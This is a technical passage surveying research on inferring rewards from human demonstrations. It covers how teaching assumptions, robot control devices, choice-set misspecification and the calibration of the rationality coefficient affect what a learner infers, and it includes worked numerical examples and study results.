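The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with the Do participants than the literal robot did with the Show participants, as the theorem predicts. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that assuming that people were teaching brought no visible benefit. The pedagogic robot had done better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so a test on simulated people alone would have favored the wrong robot.

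Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the Show group were not really teaching. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the Do group, but the pedagogic model fit better for only 70.0% of the Show group. When they simulated a group in which only 70% taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

People may also switch between teaching and acting literally. Milli and Dragan modeled this with a probability that each action comes from the pedagogic model instead of the literal one. The best single value for the Show group was 0.5, and even a 1% mixture of the other model fit far better than either model alone. In simulation, the pedagogic robot was right 97% of the time when everyone had a value of 0.5, but 90% of the time when each person had a separate value. The individual values tended to cluster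 in two groups, so a single average would have represented many participants poorly.

This variation explains only part of the result, because a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have beaten the literal one. The participants must have departed from the model in other ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. The evidence comes from one group of online participants and one kind of grid, so it shows that a good model of teaching can fail to help, but not how often this happens in other tasks.

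### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of how people teach, the mixture model. This model predicted the Show participants' actions much better, but the robot did not infer the reward any more accurately.

They explain this by separating two ways to score a human model. Its predictive likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed behavior when the reward is known. Its inferential likelihood is the probability it gives to the true rewards when only the behavior is known. For each demonstration x under the true reward θ, the two scores are

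predictive: m(x|θ)

inferential: m(x|θ)P(θ) / Σ m(x|θ′)P(θ′), summed over all possible rewards θ′,

where m is the model and P is the learner's prior. Multiplying over all the demonstrations gives the total scores.

Their counterexample has two rewards, A and B, three possible behaviors and nine demonstrations. The learner's prior gives the two rewards equal probability. The table shows how often each behavior occurred and the probability each model assigns to it.

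| | Behavior 1 | Behavior 2 | Behavior 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations under A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Demonstrations under B | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models, if the reward is A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if the reward is B | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if the reward is B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 predicts better, with a predictive likelihood of (2/3)⁶(1/3)³, four times the (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ of model 2, mainly because it gives behavior 3 a high probability under B. But this advantage does not help the learner infer the reward, because under both models behavior 1 proves that the reward is A and behavior 3 proves that it is B.

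Only the three demonstrations of behavior 2 are ambiguous. Model 1 gives each reward a probability of one half, so its inferential likelihood is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model 2 gives B a probability of two-thirds, and B is the true reward in two of the three demonstrations, so its likelihood is (1/3)(2/3)², or about 0.148. Model 2 is therefore better at inferring the reward, even though it is worse at predicting behavior. (Milli and Dragan print an exponent of 3 in Model 2's likelihood, which would reverse the result, but their data give 2.)

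The example also depends on an error in the learner's prior, which gave B a probability of one half even though B was the true reward in six of the nine demonstrations. Model 2 exaggerates how often B leads to behavior 2, which happens to correct for the prior. With a prior of two-thirds for B, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 would score 0.128. A learner with an exact model and an accurate prior would not gain, on average, from a worse model. Real learners have neither, so researchers who want to infer rewards need to test a human model on tasks where they know the reward, and also check how accurately it predicts people's actions.

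Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate assumptions about teachers. Some evidence suggests that people can also learn to teach better. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance on how to teach a robot a movement skill with only eight demonstrations. The guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on that skill and by 70% on skills the novices had not practiced teaching. Sun and colleagues measured how well the robot learned the skills, not whether it recovered a hidden reward, but gains this large suggest that untrained people who want to teach often choose much less useful demonstrations than they could.

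## Unfamiliar robot controls and recording interfaces

A person who knows what they want, plans well and chooses a helpful demonstration can still fail to get a robot arm to perform it, and the learner receives only the resulting motion. The arm doesn't move like a human arm, and people often control it through a device that makes some motions easier than others.

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, treat the device as something that modifies the person's behavior before it reaches the record:

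recorded behavior = φₓ(what the person intends, the dynamics),

where φₓ stands for the changes that device x makes. A joystick, for example, makes it easy to move in straight lines. A learner that ignores φₓ could conclude that the person prefers straight lines.

Most studies of these devices concern imitation learning, which does not infer a reward. The same flaw in a demonstration can affect imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) differently. A program that copies a shaky movement will also shake, but an IRL method can treat the shaking as noise if it has no consistent direction. If the device forces a detour, a program that copies it wastes some time on that task, but an IRL method may infer that the person dislikes the direct route. A robot that uses this inferred reward will then avoid similar routes elsewhere.

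### What each device controls

In kinesthetic teaching, or hand guiding, the person moves the robot's arm by hand while the motors cancel its weight. They control every joint, and they can feel when a joint reaches its limit or the gripper touches something. But the robot's controller is off, so the robot must repeat the motion afterwards to find the commands that produce it. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, add that the person has to think about the whole arm, not only the gripper. The person may finish one step with the arm in a position that makes the next step awkward.

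With a joystick or gamepad, each stick or button moves the gripper along one axis or rotates it around one. The user watches the robot but doesn't feel what it touches. To move the gripper diagonally while rotating it, the user must work several controls at once or split the motion into steps. Keyboards have the same drawback. In a user study, *TeleDex* (2026) found that keyboard control was easy to explain but that users struggled with rotations. A SpaceMouse is a knob that the user pushes and twists to control movement and rotation on all three axes with one hand. It sets the robot's speed, not its position, so a user who lets go too late will overshoot.

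A virtual-reality (VR) controller tracks the person's hand, and the gripper copies each change in the hand's position and angle. This feels more direct, but a wrist can turn only so far. When it reaches its limit, the person has to disengage the robot, move their hand back and start again. Li and colleagues found that this made rotation unintuitive. Other systems track a bare hand with a camera. *DexDirect* (2026) identifies noise, delay, and moments when something hides the hand from the camera as problems with using such tracking to move the arm. In its design, the person guides the arm directly with one hand while a camera tracks the other to control the robot's fingers.

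A leader arm is a robot arm that a person moves by hand while another arm, the follower, copies its motion. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), this gives precise control when the two have the same or closely matched joints. It also suits two-armed tasks because both arms stay in time with each other. The person can feel the leader's joint limits, and the system records the commands directly, so the robot doesn't need to repeat the motion. If the leader and follower don't match, a natural movement of the leader may put the follower in an awkward position.

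People can also demonstrate a task without a robot, using a handheld gripper. They feel the object directly and there is no delay, but they may reach farther or move faster than the robot can. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) contrasts this with remote control, where the robot performs every motion during the demonstration, so the recording contains only motions the robot can make.

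What demonstrators see also affects how useful their demonstrations are for training. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), novices controlled a robot hand while looking at one of three renderings of it. Among the novices' demonstrations, one group's were the least useful for training a program that received the scene as a cloud of measured points, but the most useful for training one that received selected points on the hand and the object. A person may act on a cue that is missing from the learner's data, and their behavior will then appear inconsistent in that data even if it was sensible.

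### Comparisons between devices

Li and colleagues compared hand guiding, a VR controller and a SpaceMouse on three tasks: opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing the top of a bottle of hand sanitizer. One person, who had practiced equally with all three methods, demonstrated each task 100 times with each method. The researchers then trained programs to copy the demonstrations.

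Hand guiding led to the most successful programs for the drawer and the glass but did worse on the sanitizer. The system recorded the arm's positions but didn't record how hard the person pushed, and the robot failed when it first repeated the motion. A correction allowed it to succeed but made its movements jerky.

In a separate test, 12 students needed less practice with hand guiding than with the other devices before they felt ready (p = 0.038). They also found it less frustrating and less mentally demanding, but more tiring, and most would have chosen another device to collect a large amount of data. Programs trained on a mixture of hand-guided and VR demonstrations succeeded 20% more often on average than programs trained on one kind alone. One practiced person supplied all the training data, so the results may not apply to programs trained on novices' demonstrations.

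Vanc and colleagues studied eight less experienced participants, who gave 168 demonstrations while teaching a robot three tasks by hand guiding, with a joystick and with hand gestures. The robot then repeated each recorded motion, usually at least three times. The table shows how often the repetitions succeeded and the average demonstration time.

| Task | Hand guiding | Joystick | Hand gestures |
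|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88.0%, 17 s | 99.2%, 26 s | 92.7%, 38 s |
| Touching a point with a probe | 83.0%, 20 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 72.2%, 42 s |
| Wrapping a cable | 58.1%, 24 s | 53.1%, 65 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

The joystick did best with the peg, which mostly required moving the gripper straight down. For the cable, it took almost three times as long as hand guiding and was slightly less successful. With only eight participants, the smaller differences in success could be due to chance.

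Most failures came from handling errors, such as a slipping grip or a badly aligned probe, and few from misunderstanding the goal. Some people left out the last step, which was to drop the object into a bowl. An IRL method could treat this as evidence that they didn't care where the object ended up.

The best device depended on the task, so the errors someone makes in one environment may not match the errors they make in another. In one version of the probe task, a door blocked the point that the probe had to touch. A learner might add an obstacle like this to find out which of two routes a person prefers. If one route requires turning the gripper, joystick users may avoid it because of the controls.

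Devices differ most on fast movements. In *Static Is Not Enough* (Zhou, Hou and Baraka, 2026), 25 people used a VR controller and a SpaceMouse for four tasks, with up to five attempts at each. Success rates did not differ significantly on two tasks that people could do slowly, in separate movements. A third task was to flip an object in a pan with one continuous motion. People succeeded in 31.2% of attempts with the VR controller and in none with the SpaceMouse. The SpaceMouse smooths out sudden inputs, so participants could not produce the sharp flick the task required.

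The fourth task was to pull a sheet of paper from under a bottle without moving the bottle. Success rates were 50.9% with VR and 33.3% with the SpaceMouse. VR users often failed because they moved fast enough to trigger the robot's speed limit, while SpaceMouse users often triggered the robot's self-collision protection before they reached the paper.

Everyone used the VR controller first, so fatigue may have lowered the SpaceMouse scores, although by then people had also practiced the tasks. The smoothing more convincingly explains the complete failure to flip the object. Zhou and colleagues did not record the robot's paths, so nobody can use the data to check what reward a learner would have inferred.

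### Detours that are not random

*Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the flaws in novices' demonstrations are poorly described as random noise added to a good demonstration, which is how many learning methods treat them. It analyzed recordings of 40 passersby in a university building, who each used an Xbox controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar of toppings and pour some onto ice cream. Each person had up to three minutes to practice and only one attempt.

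Two robot experts labeled the recordings and a third checked their work. They found four kinds of sidetrack:

- exploration, in which the person tries out several kinds of movement that don't advance the task, often at the start;
- mistakes, which don't help the task or actively harm it;
- alignment, in which the person moves back and forth to line the gripper up with an object;
- pauses of at least one second.

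The average demonstration contained 14.5 sidetracks, which took up about 48% of the recorded time. Thirty-three of the 40 people completed the task.

Sidetracks were somewhat more common when people moved from one part of the task to the next. About 55% fell within a window around these changes that covered 40% of the time. Of the alignment movements, 73% started and ended within 10 cm of a jar or the ice cream cup. This is partly true by definition, because alignment means lining the gripper up with something.

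The controller also affected the shape of the path. People used only one control 75% of the time the robot was moving. Moving the gripper 30 cm forward and then 40 cm sideways covers 70 cm, while the direct path is 50 cm. Like the Lunar Lander players, these people shared a tendency, so combining their demonstrations would not average it out.

Some of the apparent noise had a purpose. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), the study that collected the recordings, reports that 14 people shook the jar slightly to test the grip and 17 poured out a little first to see whether the jar was in the right place. These people were gathering information, which the usual IRL methods assume a demonstrator doesn't need to do.

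An IRL method could easily mistake a pause for a preference. The system recorded the robot five times a second, so a three-second pause appears as 15 separate decisions to stay still. Suppose staying still is 1.5 times as likely at each step if the person likes having the gripper near the jar. A learner that treats the steps as independent evidence will favor this explanation by about 440 to 1, even though the person may have been looking for the right button.

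### Motions the person could not make

The SpaceMouse users tilted the pan gently because they couldn't flick it with that device. A flick was therefore not in their choice set, which is the set of behaviors they could have produced. A learner that includes the flick in that set will interpret the limits of the device as a preference, and might infer that the users wanted to keep the food in the pan.

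Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, use the Boltzmann-rational model to explain the problem. If C is the choice set and R(j) is the total reward of a path j, then

P(j|R,C) = exp(βR(j)) / Σ exp(βR(k)), summed over all paths k in C.

The learner has no access to C, so it has to assume one. In one example, a person uses a joystick to make a robot carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills three-quarters of the coffee.

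Suppose the learner considers two rewards. Each quarter of a cup spilled gives a reward of −1 under "upright" and +1 under "spill". The person could have spilled either three quarters or the whole cup. The table shows how the learner interprets the demonstration under three assumptions about the choice set when β = 1.

| Quarters the learner thinks the person could have spilled | Probability under "upright" | Probability under "spill" | Odds |
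|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 (too many options) | 3% | 23% | 7 to 1 for "spill" |
| 3 or 4 (correct) | 73% | 27% | 2.7 to 1 for "upright" |
| only 3 (too few options) | 100% | 100% | even |

After three such demonstrations, a learner that assumes the demonstrator had more options than they really did favors "spill" by about 400 to 1. A learner that assumes the correct set of options favors "upright" by 20 to 1, and one that assumes too few options learns nothing.

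Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this result for a person who always chooses the best option available to them. Under this assumption, a demonstration either rules out a reward or leaves it possible. Adding options to the learner's choice set can only rule out more rewards, because the learner assumes the person would have chosen any better option, including ones they never had. The learner therefore becomes at least as confident as it would be with the true choice set, and in the worst case it is certain of the wrong reward. Jonnavittula and Losey call this learner risk-seeking, meaning overconfident. A learner that removes options leaves more rewards possible, and in the worst case it learns nothing from the demonstrations. They call this learner risk-averse.

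The learner can't solve the problem by waiting for the person to show everything they can do, because people rarely demonstrate options they don't like. In the coffee example, suppose the person can only tilt the cup or turn it over completely, and β = 5. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that after 50 demonstrations, the learner has at most a 29% chance of having seen the person turn it over.

Their method instead starts with the paths the person did show. It then adds versions that the person could probably have produced with less care or effort:

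- paths with small random errors;
- similar paths that need fewer joystick inputs;
- similar paths in which the person holds the joystick steadier.

In the coffee example, these versions tend to spill more, so by comparison the person's own path looks like an effort to keep the cup upright.

In a test of the method, ten students used a joystick to demonstrate three tasks with built-in difficulties to a robot arm. They had to reach a bin behind an obstacle without being able to rotate the gripper, stack a marker while the arm moved unpredictably, and carry a cup that tilted whenever the arm moved across the table. This study measured the inferred reward itself, unlike the device comparisons. The method estimated the reward more accurately than one that assumed people could produce any path, and the robot's resulting behavior was closer to the best possible. It also did better than a method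 that considered only paths with random errors.

This is direct evidence that the assumed choice set affects the reward a learner infers from real people. But the researchers had deliberately made the desired motions impossible or very difficult, which favors a method that expects people to have limits. A skilled person who chose to tilt the cup would look much like someone who couldn't keep it upright. Jonnavittula and Losey note that the settings for generating the simpler paths may need adjusting for each environment.

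### Five kinds of choice-set error

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) classifies these errors by how the assumed choice set differs from the real one, and by whether the person could have given the best demonstration from the two sets combined. In the classes whose names begin with A, the person could have given that demonstration.

Freedman and colleagues simulated all five classes in four grids with lava and a goal, using 24 randomly generated pairs of choice sets for each class. The table shows the average regret, meaning the reward lost compared with a learner that knew the true choice set. A negative number means the wrong assumption happened to help.

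| Class | Error in the assumed choice set | Best demonstration available to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds unavailable options | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds unavailable options | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong choice set usually did no harm. The high average for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

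In the worst B3 cases, the learner infers the opposite of the true reward. This can happen when the person's best option is the worst one the learner considers. In one simulation, the person had only two paths available, both poor, and chose the one that crossed slightly less lava. The learner didn't consider the other path, but did consider shorter ones with less lava. The chosen path was the longest of those it considered and crossed the most lava, so the learner concluded that the person liked both lava and long paths.

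The coffee example shows why leaving out a bad option makes this error worse. A learner whose model allows the person to spill anything from nothing to the whole cup favors "spill" by 7 to 1. If the model leaves out the whole cup, three quarters of a cup becomes the largest possible spill, and the odds rise to 20 to 1 because the learner no longer accounts for the worse spill the person avoided.

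Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming a large choice set may be safer, because it makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming a small one. The papers also disagree about confidence. Freedman and colleagues found that adding unavailable options tended to make the learner underconfident in both A2 and B2.

The disagreement about confidence is possible because the proof by Jonnavittula and Losey assumes that people always choose perfectly, while the learner in the simulations allowed for some randomness. Suppose a skilled person, whose only alternative was to spill everything, keeps the cup upright. With β = 1, the learner favors "upright" by 55 to 1. If the learner's set of options wrongly includes four other ways to carry the cup without spilling, the person's path becomes less likely under "upright", and the odds fall to about 12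 to 1. Adding options as good as the demonstration can therefore make a learner less confident, while adding much better options can make it confident in the wrong reward.

When a person uses unfamiliar controls, the main danger is that the learner's choice set will include better motions than the device allows. Jonnavittula and Losey's advice fits this case better, and they tested it with people. The benefit Freedman and colleagues found for A2 was small and varied widely, and it mirrors the A1 result because the two classes contain the same pairs of choice sets with the roles reversed. Freedman and colleagues' results still give good reason to include bad options that the person could have chosen, as Jonnavittula and Losey's method does.

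Hand-held grippers can cause a different mismatch, in which the person makes a motion outside the set of choices the learner assumes are possible. Freedman and colleagues set this case aside because the learner can immediately detect that its choice set is wrong and fall back on a safe policy.

### Skill, practice and guidance

Demonstrations vary greatly with the operator's skill. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021), the study behind the robomimic datasets, grouped demonstrations from several people as better, okay or worse. In the Can task, these groups averaged 143, 181 and 304 steps. The worse demonstrations also varied much more in length. A learner that assumed everyone was equally able might infer that the less skilled operators cared less about finishing quickly. Difficult controls may also make people's choices more random, a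 possibility Ghosal and colleagues studied using slippery controls.

Some skills improve quickly with practice. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 23 of the 25 participants pulled out the paper with the VR controller within five attempts. Practice with the SpaceMouse could not similarly help people flip the object if the device smoothed out every flick.

Being able to move the robot is also different from knowing which demonstrations it needs. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, measured how efficiently people teach:

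teaching efficiency = share of the test cases the robot can handle / number of demonstrations.

If a robot can handle 80% of the cases after five demonstrations, for example, the efficiency is 16%.

In the first experiment, 30 people with no background in robotics guided a small robot by hand through a maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting area. Without feedback, median efficiency was 7.6%. It rose to 13.4% when people could see, after each demonstration, which starting points the robot could now handle. Adding rules about where to start the next demonstration brought it to 14%, not a significant further gain.

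The rise from 7.6% to 13.4% is an increase of 76%. Sena and Howard call it an improvement of about 180%, but the new figure is about 1.8 times the old one. Practice may also have contributed, because the same people worked under all three conditions.

In the second experiment, 36 plant nursery workers, split into four separate groups, taught a robot arm to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions. Each worker had five minutes to get used to the arm, then taught the task three times. After every demonstration, one group watched the robot try the same five plants, four at the corners of the tray and one in the middle. This group's average efficiency was 23.5%, compared with 12.8% for a group with no feedback during teaching, 13.9% for one that saw the robot repeat the latest demonstration, and 15.3% for one that chose which plants to test. The first group's efficiency was about 68% higher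 than the average of the other three.

Repetition alone did not significantly improve teaching. By the third session, efficiency was 27.0% for the group that watched the five test plants and 11.4% for the group with no feedback. People apparently needed to see what the robot had failed to learn, and they were not good at choosing tests that would reveal those gaps.

*Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports that guidance improved teaching quality by 79% on the skill people had practiced and by 64% on other skills, and that the improvement lasted. These gains are similar to those Sun and colleagues found. Most people without guidance kept changing the direction of their inputs but not the size.

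As with Sun and colleagues' results, the gains may not carry over to inferring a reward. Guidance also changes what can be inferred from a demonstration. In the maze experiment, one rule was to start within 4 cm of a path that already worked. A learner that didn't account for this rule could mistake people's choice of starting point for a preference.

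## Noise that varies with difficulty and practice

People make mistakes even when they understand a task, plan far enough ahead and can work the controls. The Boltzmann-rational model with a single rationality coefficient β does not account for difficulty, so it predicts the same error rate in a familiar corridor as in an unfamiliar maze if the options differ in value by the same amount.

### Ten choices

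Suppose a person makes ten choices between two options, where the better one is always worth 1 more, and picks the better one eight times. With a gap of 1, the model's odds of picking the better option are e^β to 1, so the best-fitting β is ln(8/2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

Suppose a learner sees the same choices without knowing the reward. It compares the true reward with its reverse, under which the other option is always worth 1 more. Each correct choice multiplies the odds for the true reward by e^β, and each mistake divides them by e^β. Eight correct choices and two mistakes give odds of e^(6β) to 1. With β = 1.39, that is about 4,000 to 1. A learner that assumes β = 5 gets about 10 trillion to 1 from the same data.

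Both learners reach the right answer, but they might not if the first two choices are the mistakes and the learners stop there. The odds in favor of the wrong reward are then 16 to 1 for the learner with β = 1.39 and about 22,000 to 1 for the learner with β = 5.

A learner might well stop as soon as it is 99% sure. If it assumes β = 5, a single choice gives odds of 148 to 1, so it stops after that choice. It is wrong 20% of the time, although it estimates the risk at below 1%. If it assumes β = 1.39, it waits until the demonstrator has chosen one option four more times than the other, and it is wrong only about 0.4% of the time.

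### Easy and hard tasks together

An average β can be wrong for every task used to fit it. Suppose a person picks the better option 95% of the time in a familiar environment and 65% of the time in a designed one. A learner that calibrates equally on both measures an 80% success rate and again fits β = 1.39. The table shows how strongly one choice favors a reward when the gap is 1.

| Environment | Correct β | Correct odds from one choice | Odds with β = 1.39 |
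|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.94 | 19 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Designed | 0.62 | 1.9 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

The learner trusts the person too little in the familiar environment and too much in the designed one. These errors don't cancel out, because the learner uses the designed environment to settle questions it can't settle in the familiar one. If the person makes three mistakes in the designed environment, the learner favors the wrong reward by 64 to 1, when the evidence supports only about 6 to 1. If it had estimated the person's reliability only in the familiar environment, the odds would be about 6,900 to 1.

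Published values of β are also a poor substitute for measuring it. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) cites behavioral estimates of β between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. If two options' payoffs differ by 0.1, people would choose the better one 60% of the time at β = 4 and 83% of the time at β = 16.

### Fitting β to known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues measured β with calibration tasks. When a person chose option c under the known reward r, they looked for the β that maximizes

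βr(c) − log Σ exp(βr(k)), summed over all available options k.

This is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the choice. With several choices, the learner adds these terms and fits one β to all of them.

Simulated people moved around a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colors, and the reward depended on the colors they stepped on. The learner estimated β from five responses to each of four known rewards, with an average error of about 0.05. It then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. When the simulated people were very erratic, it did much better than a learner that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one that knew the true β.

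Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain why overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it:

1. If the person always chooses the best option, no reward explains the choices better than the true one, whatever β the learner assumes.
2. The learner becomes more confident as the assumed β increases.
3. If the person chooses an option worth Δ less than the best one, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e^(−βΔ).

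For a mistake that loses 1 unit of reward, the limit in the third proposition is 25% when β = 1.39 and 0.7% when β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 therefore treats one ordinary mistake as strong evidence against the true reward.

The first proposition is not true in general, and its proof leaves out the sum in the Boltzmann formula. If a person picks an option that is better by 1, a reward that makes it better by 2 would make that choice more likely at any finite β above zero. The proposition does hold when the only alternative is the reverse of the true reward, as in the ten choices. The proof of the second proposition compares β = 0, where the learner's belief doesn't change, with the limit as β goes to infinity, where the learner rules out every reward under which the choice was not the best.

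A low β has drawbacks too. In the simulations, it made the estimated reward values less accurate, although the resulting behavior was about as good. It also slows learning. In the ten-choice example, a learner that assumes β = 0.5 needs one option to be ten choices ahead, instead of four, before it is 99% sure.

### Slippery controls and easy comparisons

Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration with seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and then made 25 comparisons under five known rewards. They demonstrated by steering a piece across the grid with arrow keys. The game ran at six steps per second, and the piece kept sliding in its last direction unless the person pressed a key, so half a second of hesitation added three moves to the record. In the comparisons, they had unlimited time to choose between two finished paths and could see how long each path stayed on each color.

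For each reward, the researchers fitted β to the person's responses under the other four rewards. Using the fitted β instead of assuming β = 1 improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of response to request (p = 0.0001).

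The study had only seven participants, and its 35 trials were not fully independent because each person supplied five. Everyone gave demonstrations first, so practice with the rewards may have helped with the comparisons. The demonstrations also combined sliding with time pressure, so the study can't separate their effects. Still, it shows with real people that a fitted β can help when the calibration tasks use the same difficult controls as the real task.

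Comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations even when people are equally reliable at both. Suppose a learner wants to know whether a person prefers orange or purple tiles, and there are 20 possible paths. The orange path is worth 1 to someone who prefers orange and −1 to someone who prefers purple, and the purple path is worth the reverse. The other 18 paths are worth 0 to both. With β = 1, a demonstrator takes one of these 18 about 85% of the time, and the learner gains no information about the preference. If the learner instead asks the person to compare the orange and purple paths, 88% of the answers are right, so every answer gives odds of about 7 to 1.

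With β = 5, a demonstrator takes an uninformative path only 11% of the time, so comparisons lose most of this advantage. Demonstrations can then be better if the learner doesn't know which colors matter, because a reliable demonstrator will go to the color they care about, while a comparison about the wrong colors reveals nothing. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative at low β and demonstrations were more informative at high β.

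This is why β mattered so much when the learner could choose its queries. A learner that models people as equally reliable with slippery controls and with comparisons may keep requesting demonstrations that contain little information.

### When a fitted β hides a systematic error

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated three biases to test whether fitting β still helps when mistakes follow a pattern. Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards, those with an "extremal" bias focused on the most intense moment, and optimists and pessimists misjudged how likely good outcomes were.

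Fitting β helped with the first two biases but not with optimism or pessimism. When simulated people were both short-sighted and extremal, the average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 for a learner that knew the exact biases. A regret of 0 is as good as knowing the true reward, and 1 is no better than acting at random. Part of the benefit seems to come from using a lower β. For short-sighted people, assuming β = 0.5 brought the results closer to those with a fitted value, while assuming β = 5 made them worse.

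The best-fitting β for short-sighted people was about the same whatever reward they had, so a value from calibration tasks carried over to new rewards. For optimists and pessimists, it varied from one reward to another. When people were extremely short-sighted, β was stable and the model fit well, but it predicted almost the same behavior for many rewards, so the learner could not identify the true one.

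The same β can fit the ten choices even if the person's errors come from a false belief rather than chance. Suppose two of the choices were wrong because the person believed a harmless ledge in those CoinRun levels was deadly, and the other eight were correct. The best-fitting β is still 1.39, although the person never makes a random mistake. If the learner then collects five choices in levels with such ledges, all five are wrong, and it favors the wrong reward by about 1,000 to 1.

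If the learner had calibrated only on levels with ledges, it would have seen no correct choices, and the best nonnegative β would have been 0. It would then have ignored the person's choices on those levels, which wastes them but does no harm. A positive β can reduce the weight of a wrong choice but can't turn it into evidence for the right reward.

A fitted β is therefore tolerable when mistakes do not consistently favor one answer and the person is about as reliable in the calibration tasks as in the environment where the learner uses β. The learner should check where the mistakes occurred before averaging them. If the two mistakes had been random, the chance of them falling on exactly the two ledge levels would have been 1 in 45.

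### Reliability that depends on the person and the state

One alternative is to estimate each person's reliability separately. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe person i's behavior as a mixture of expert and random actions:

πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) π\*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of actions).

Here π\* is the expert policy and ρᵢ(s) is person i's expertise in state s, between 0 and 1. The learner estimates both from demonstrations labeled with the demonstrator's identity but not their skill.

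With data from six operators of a robot arm, this method raised the average success rate across different mixtures of operators from 61.6% to 66.4%, but it made no difference when the learner used all six operators' data. In chess endgames, its estimates ranked five groups of players correctly by skill.

Letting expertise vary between states did not improve results on either set of human data. It did help in a simulation with three tasks, where each demonstrator was expert at one and almost random at the others. The learned policy scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. Beliaev and colleagues studied imitation, so their results do not show whether the method would improve an inferred reward.

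*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) applied the idea to rewards and added a separate term for consistent errors. The method assumes that person i acts on a distorted reward R + εᵢ, with their own rationality coefficient βᵢ. In simulated grids, its policies performed 30.3% better on average than those from standard IRL. The advantage was greatest when people were consistent but wrong, which is the case a single β describes worst.

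The method has no unique solution, because the learner could set the shared reward R to zero and explain all the demonstrations with individual errors. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalizing large errors. But putting an error that everyone shares into R also reduces the penalty, so the method would probably not correct a mistaken belief about gravity shared by all the players of a game.

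Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function β(s), because the state is often the best available sign that an environment has become unfamiliar. The probability of a path is then

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ β(s)R(s)), summed over the states s on the path.

This formula also describes a person with β = 1 whose reward in each state is β(s)R(s). A learner observing only one person can't tell whether that person is unreliable around blue tiles or cares little about them. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share a reward but differ in reliability. The paper describes planned tests with human data that had not been run. A preliminary check recovered the settings of simulated agents that followed the model exactly.

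Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and set β for each answer in the comparisons used to train language models. A language model estimates the probability that an answer reflects a known bias, such as anchoring, and the learner lowers β for answers that seem biased. An answer that avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps its full weight. The method made the trained models less likely to prefer biased answers, but the researchers constructed the biased preferences from questions with known right answers. A learner in a designed environment would have to recognize a mistaken move without knowing the reward.

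### The first few attempts

Error rates can fall quickly as people get used to a new system. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026), people with little remote-control experience had to line up a virtual marker with a physical one. They succeeded less than half the time in their first two attempts, but everyone succeeded by the sixth.

The effect of practice depends on the task. *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026) measured how long pairs of people took to flip an object with a humanoid robot. Their time fell by about 25% from one block of attempts to the next, while the time to flip it back did not change detectably. All eight failures happened during the harder first flip, five of them in the first of the four blocks.

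Experience with a task may not carry over to a new device. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), surgeons and residents performed steadily when moving eye-surgery instruments by hand but improved steeply when using a robot. Across all participants, time with the robot fell by 27 seconds per trial and was still falling in the fourth trial. Measures limited by the robot's speed and joints showed no detectable improvement.

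Novices may still fail often after some practice. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, novices practiced for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times. With the standard display, they then succeeded in 53% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between people, while experts succeeded in 90%.

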